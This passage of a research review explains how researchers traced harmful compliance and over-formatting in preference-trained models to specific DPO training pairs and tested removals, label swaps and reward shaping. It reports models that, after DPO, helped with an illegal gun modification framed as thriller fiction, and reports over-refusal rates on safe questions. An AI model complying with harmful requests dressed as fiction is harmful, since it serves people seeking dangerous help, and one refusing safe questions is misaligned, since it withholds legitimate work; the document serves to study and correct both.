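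Retraining shows only the combined effect of removing the 30,000 pairs, so some of them may have had no influence. After their removal, 2.86% of responses were still harmful, compared with almost none after SFT. The difference could come from lower-ranked pairs, or from many ordinary pairs that each reward following instructions a little more closely.

### Side effects and cost

Removing the 30,000 pairs did not harm the model's performance in mathematics or instruction-following. Refusal of safe XSTest questions rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, about six more questions out of 250. It rose almost as much, to 8.8%, after random removals, so the choice of pairs was probably not the main cause.

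Swapping labels had larger side effects. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to 68.2%, and over-refusal rose to 11.2%. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs had nearly the same effects (68.5% and 10.8%) and also reduced harmful responses to 4.96%. Both swaps moved the model back towards the SFT checkpoint, which scored 53.8% in mathematics and refused 14.4% of the safe questions. Part of the 78% reduction in harmful responses from the targeted swaps therefore came from weakening DPO in general. The targeted swaps still produced about two-thirds fewer harmful responses than the random ones.

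Xiao and Aranguri also removed data by source model. For each ranking, they found the four models whose preferred responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of them. The best result came from the ranking that compared each pair with the 150 behaviour vectors separately and used the highest score. Its four models were Gemma 2 27B, GPT-4o and two InternLM models. Removing their data cut harmful responses by about 84%, with no loss in mathematics performance.

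| Ranking used to choose the four models | Share of preferred responses they wrote | Harmful responses after removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest match with any one behaviour vector | 24% | 1.17% |
| Match with the average behaviour vector | 26% | 2.33% |
| LLM judge | 8% | 3.03% |
| Gradients | 13% | 3.28% |

The standard version of the method gave a 69% reduction, so 84% is the best of several attempts. Reaching 84% also required removing at least a quarter of the dataset, three times as much as the 30,000 pairs. The researchers don't report a control that removed four random models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came simply from having less data. The four models were not especially bad sources either. About 1.2% of GPT-4o's preferred responses were among the top 3,000, compared with 0.8% for the whole dataset.

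Ranking the whole dataset with the behaviour vector cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the LLM judge. These figures leave out the cost of making the vector. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 400 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million. At the price per response implied by the $500 judge ranking, the scoring would cost about $2,100. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the LLM judge did not need them, so the judge may have been the cheapest of the three for a single investigation. All three methods need a full DPO run to confirm the result.

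### Finding a behaviour without knowing what to look for

The steps so far require someone to have already noticed the weakness. To look for unknown changes, Xiao and Aranguri compared random test prompts with random training pairs and grouped those with similar patterns of scores. One group reflected heavier formatting, with the model using about six times as many bold markers per response after DPO. Another reflected longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards. This group matched training pairs that rewarded compliance.

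A fourth group of pairs taught the model to refuse similar requests, so the dataset contained conflicting examples. Someone who read only the good examples would have misjudged what the model would learn.

It is less clear that this approach can find the formatting weakness by itself. Goodfire says the researchers first noticed the weakness in the collection of real conversations, where many requests had the same unusual format. The paper presents it as something the grouping method found, but Goodfire doesn't claim that grouping alone would have revealed it.

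The researchers also used this approach to find a weakness in Olmo 3 7B. On a set of harmful role-play prompts, the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO. They took these prompts from a group that the method had already linked to harmful compliance, so the increase on role-play requests in general may be smaller.

### Predicting changes from Dolci before training

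Before DPO, Bhalla and colleagues searched about 260,000 preference pairs from Dolci for possible problems. They looked for concepts that appear more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones. To do this, they first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of about 65,000. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic, a writing style or the language of a refusal.

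The method then has four steps:

1. Run both responses in each pair through the model, recording how often each feature is active.
2. Group features that tend to occur together, which gives 814 feature groups.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 topic groups, based on the features in both responses but not on which response was preferred.
4. Within each topic group, measure whether each feature group appears more in the preferred or the rejected responses, and compare the result with the rest of the dataset.

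The third step keeps the test from being circular, because grouping pairs by which response won would guarantee groups with one-sided preferences. The comparison in the fourth step removes effects found throughout the dataset, such as preferred responses being longer.

For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, the score is:

$$
u_{i,m} = \frac{\text{features found in the preferred response} - \text{features found in the rejected response}}{\text{features in group } m}
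$$

A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on more than 1% of the response's tokens. If one of a group of 10 refusal features is present in the preferred response and seven are present in the rejected one, the pair's score is $(1-7)/10 = -0.6$. If the average score is −0.30 for pairs about crime fiction and 0.05 for all other pairs, the difference is −0.35. The method would then predict that DPO makes refusals less common in responses about crime fiction.

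To test their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO, had the original and trained versions answer prompts from Dolci, and measured how the features changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes between feature groups ($R^2 = 0.9$). A related method that starts from the topic of the prompt and so finds rarer behaviours had an $R^2$ of 0.58.

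The 0.9 figure is strong evidence that DPO moves the model towards the features of preferred responses. It doesn't mean that the method can predict 90% of the change in a refusal rate, because the researchers tested features rather than benchmark scores and used prompts from the dataset they had trained on. Common features such as formatting could also account for much of the fit, while a rare safety problem would hardly affect it.

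### Unsafe compliance in Dolci

Refusal was one of the concepts the method predicted would change. The researchers found Dolci pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected response declined. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that many of these requests used a fictional setting to seem legitimate. One described a search for an illegal substance in an invented world without ethics.

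The trained model behaved similarly. Before DPO, it refused a request for details of an illegal gun modification that the user said was for a thriller. After DPO, it accepted the premise and tried to help. Goodfire reports that a model trained on a corrected dataset refused the request.

Bhalla and colleagues then compared SFT and DPO versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 70B. DPO used Dolci's preference data for the first three models and Tülu 3's for the last. After DPO, the models refused fewer harmful requests on HarmBench. They also refused fewer harmless requests on XSTest and among the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak.

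The paper describes the XSTest result as a decline in one place and as a drop in over-refusal in another. Both could be true, because XSTest has both safe and unsafe questions. Together, the results suggest that DPO made the models more willing to answer requests of all kinds. They don't show whether the models also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Comparing these results with Olmo 3's published scores

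These findings agree with the developers' published results for the largest models, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, whose safety scores also fell during DPO. The exception is Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose published score rose by 0.4 points. The Think models' scores also rose during DPO, but this doesn't conflict with the findings because those models trained on different preference pairs.

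The training data can't explain the difference in the 7B model, since Bhalla and colleagues used the official SFT checkpoint and the same Dolci pairs. But they reran the DPO stage instead of testing the official DPO checkpoint. In Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, repeating DPO with a different seed changed refusal rates by several points, so the two 7B models may differ by chance.

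The choice of test is at least as likely an explanation. The published score combines several tests, while HarmBench measures only how a model responds to harmful requests. If the combined score also rewards answering harmless requests, fewer over-refusals could have offset a lower score on harmful ones. This could also explain why Xiao and Aranguri found a large increase in harmful role-play in a model whose overall score barely changed.

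The sizes of the changes can't be compared directly because Bhalla and colleagues chart theirs as percentage changes from the SFT checkpoint. A fall from 80 to 76 refusals per 100 requests, for example, is a 5% change but only 4 percentage points. Running HarmBench on the two official 7B checkpoints, which are both public, would show whether the test or the repeated training explains the difference.

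The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) accepted the main finding in September 2026, writing that preference training had made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests and that Goodfire had traced part of this to individual Dolci pairs. Ai2 did not report a separate test.

### Correcting the training

Knowing which examples reward compliance doesn't guarantee an easy fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried removing the examples, changing the model's activations during training, and changing the reward. The last method, reward shaping, adds a score for a wanted concept to the training signal or subtracts one for an unwanted concept, much like Yang and colleagues' penalty on harmful search queries.

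Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusal of harmful requests while reducing over-refusal, and it kept much of the general improvement from DPO. Removing examples can stop a model from learning to comply, but it can't make the model refuse more often than it did before. Reward shaping can strengthen refusal beyond what the model would learn from the dataset.

Corrections can also affect behaviours they don't target. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually became less common too. They cite *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) as earlier evidence that post-training can make responses over-formatted. A correction aimed at refusal could have similar side effects, because refusals tend to be short and plainly formatted.

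The source of a behaviour can be hard to find when it lies in an earlier training stage. Dolci's preference data contains a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills nearby fish, with the story as the preferred response and a refusal as the rejected one. DPO made the model more willing to write such stories, and it still had this effect after the researchers removed matching examples from the preference data. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest that other preference pairs had strengthened a behaviour the model learned during SFT.

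The same could happen with refusal. If a model complies with harmful requests because of its SFT data, researchers who examine only the preference pairs might attribute the compliance to examples that only strengthened it. Retraining without those examples would still reduce the compliance, which would seem to confirm the wrong origin. To find the origin, researchers would also have to remove the SFT examples and repeat both training stages.

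### Agentic and RL data

Neither paper traces a change in tool use or a behaviour learned during RL. Xiao and Aranguri say they have not tested their method on SFT or RL from human feedback. Goodfire lists SFT and RL with verifiable rewards among its plans, although Bhalla and colleagues have already adapted their search for concepts to SFT data in the fan-fiction case.

Preference pairs suit these methods because each pair contrasts a better response with a worse one. An RL task contains no responses, but researchers could build a similar contrast from the model's high-scoring and low-scoring attempts at the task if they had saved them. Those attempts also change as the model learns. Removing a task early in training would alter the attempts at every later task, so a ranking based on one run might not predict the result of another.

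Behaviour vectors average over every token in a response, so they can miss a short harmful action in a long agentic record. In a 3,000-token record, a 30-token command that deletes the wrong file makes up 1% of the average. Two records that differ only in that command could have almost identical vectors. Averaging over the tool calls alone might help, but researchers would have to check the resulting ranking by retraining the agent and measuring both harmful and harmless tool use.

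More independent tests of the existing methods would also be useful. Aranguri, an author of both papers, works at Goodfire, which is building these techniques into Silico, its platform for model developers. The preference data in both papers come from one institute, largely because few other developers publish the preference pairs and checkpoints that such experiments require. Other groups can repeat the OLMo 2 experiment with the same public files and several training seeds, which would show whether the behaviour vector really ranks pairs better than an LLM judge.
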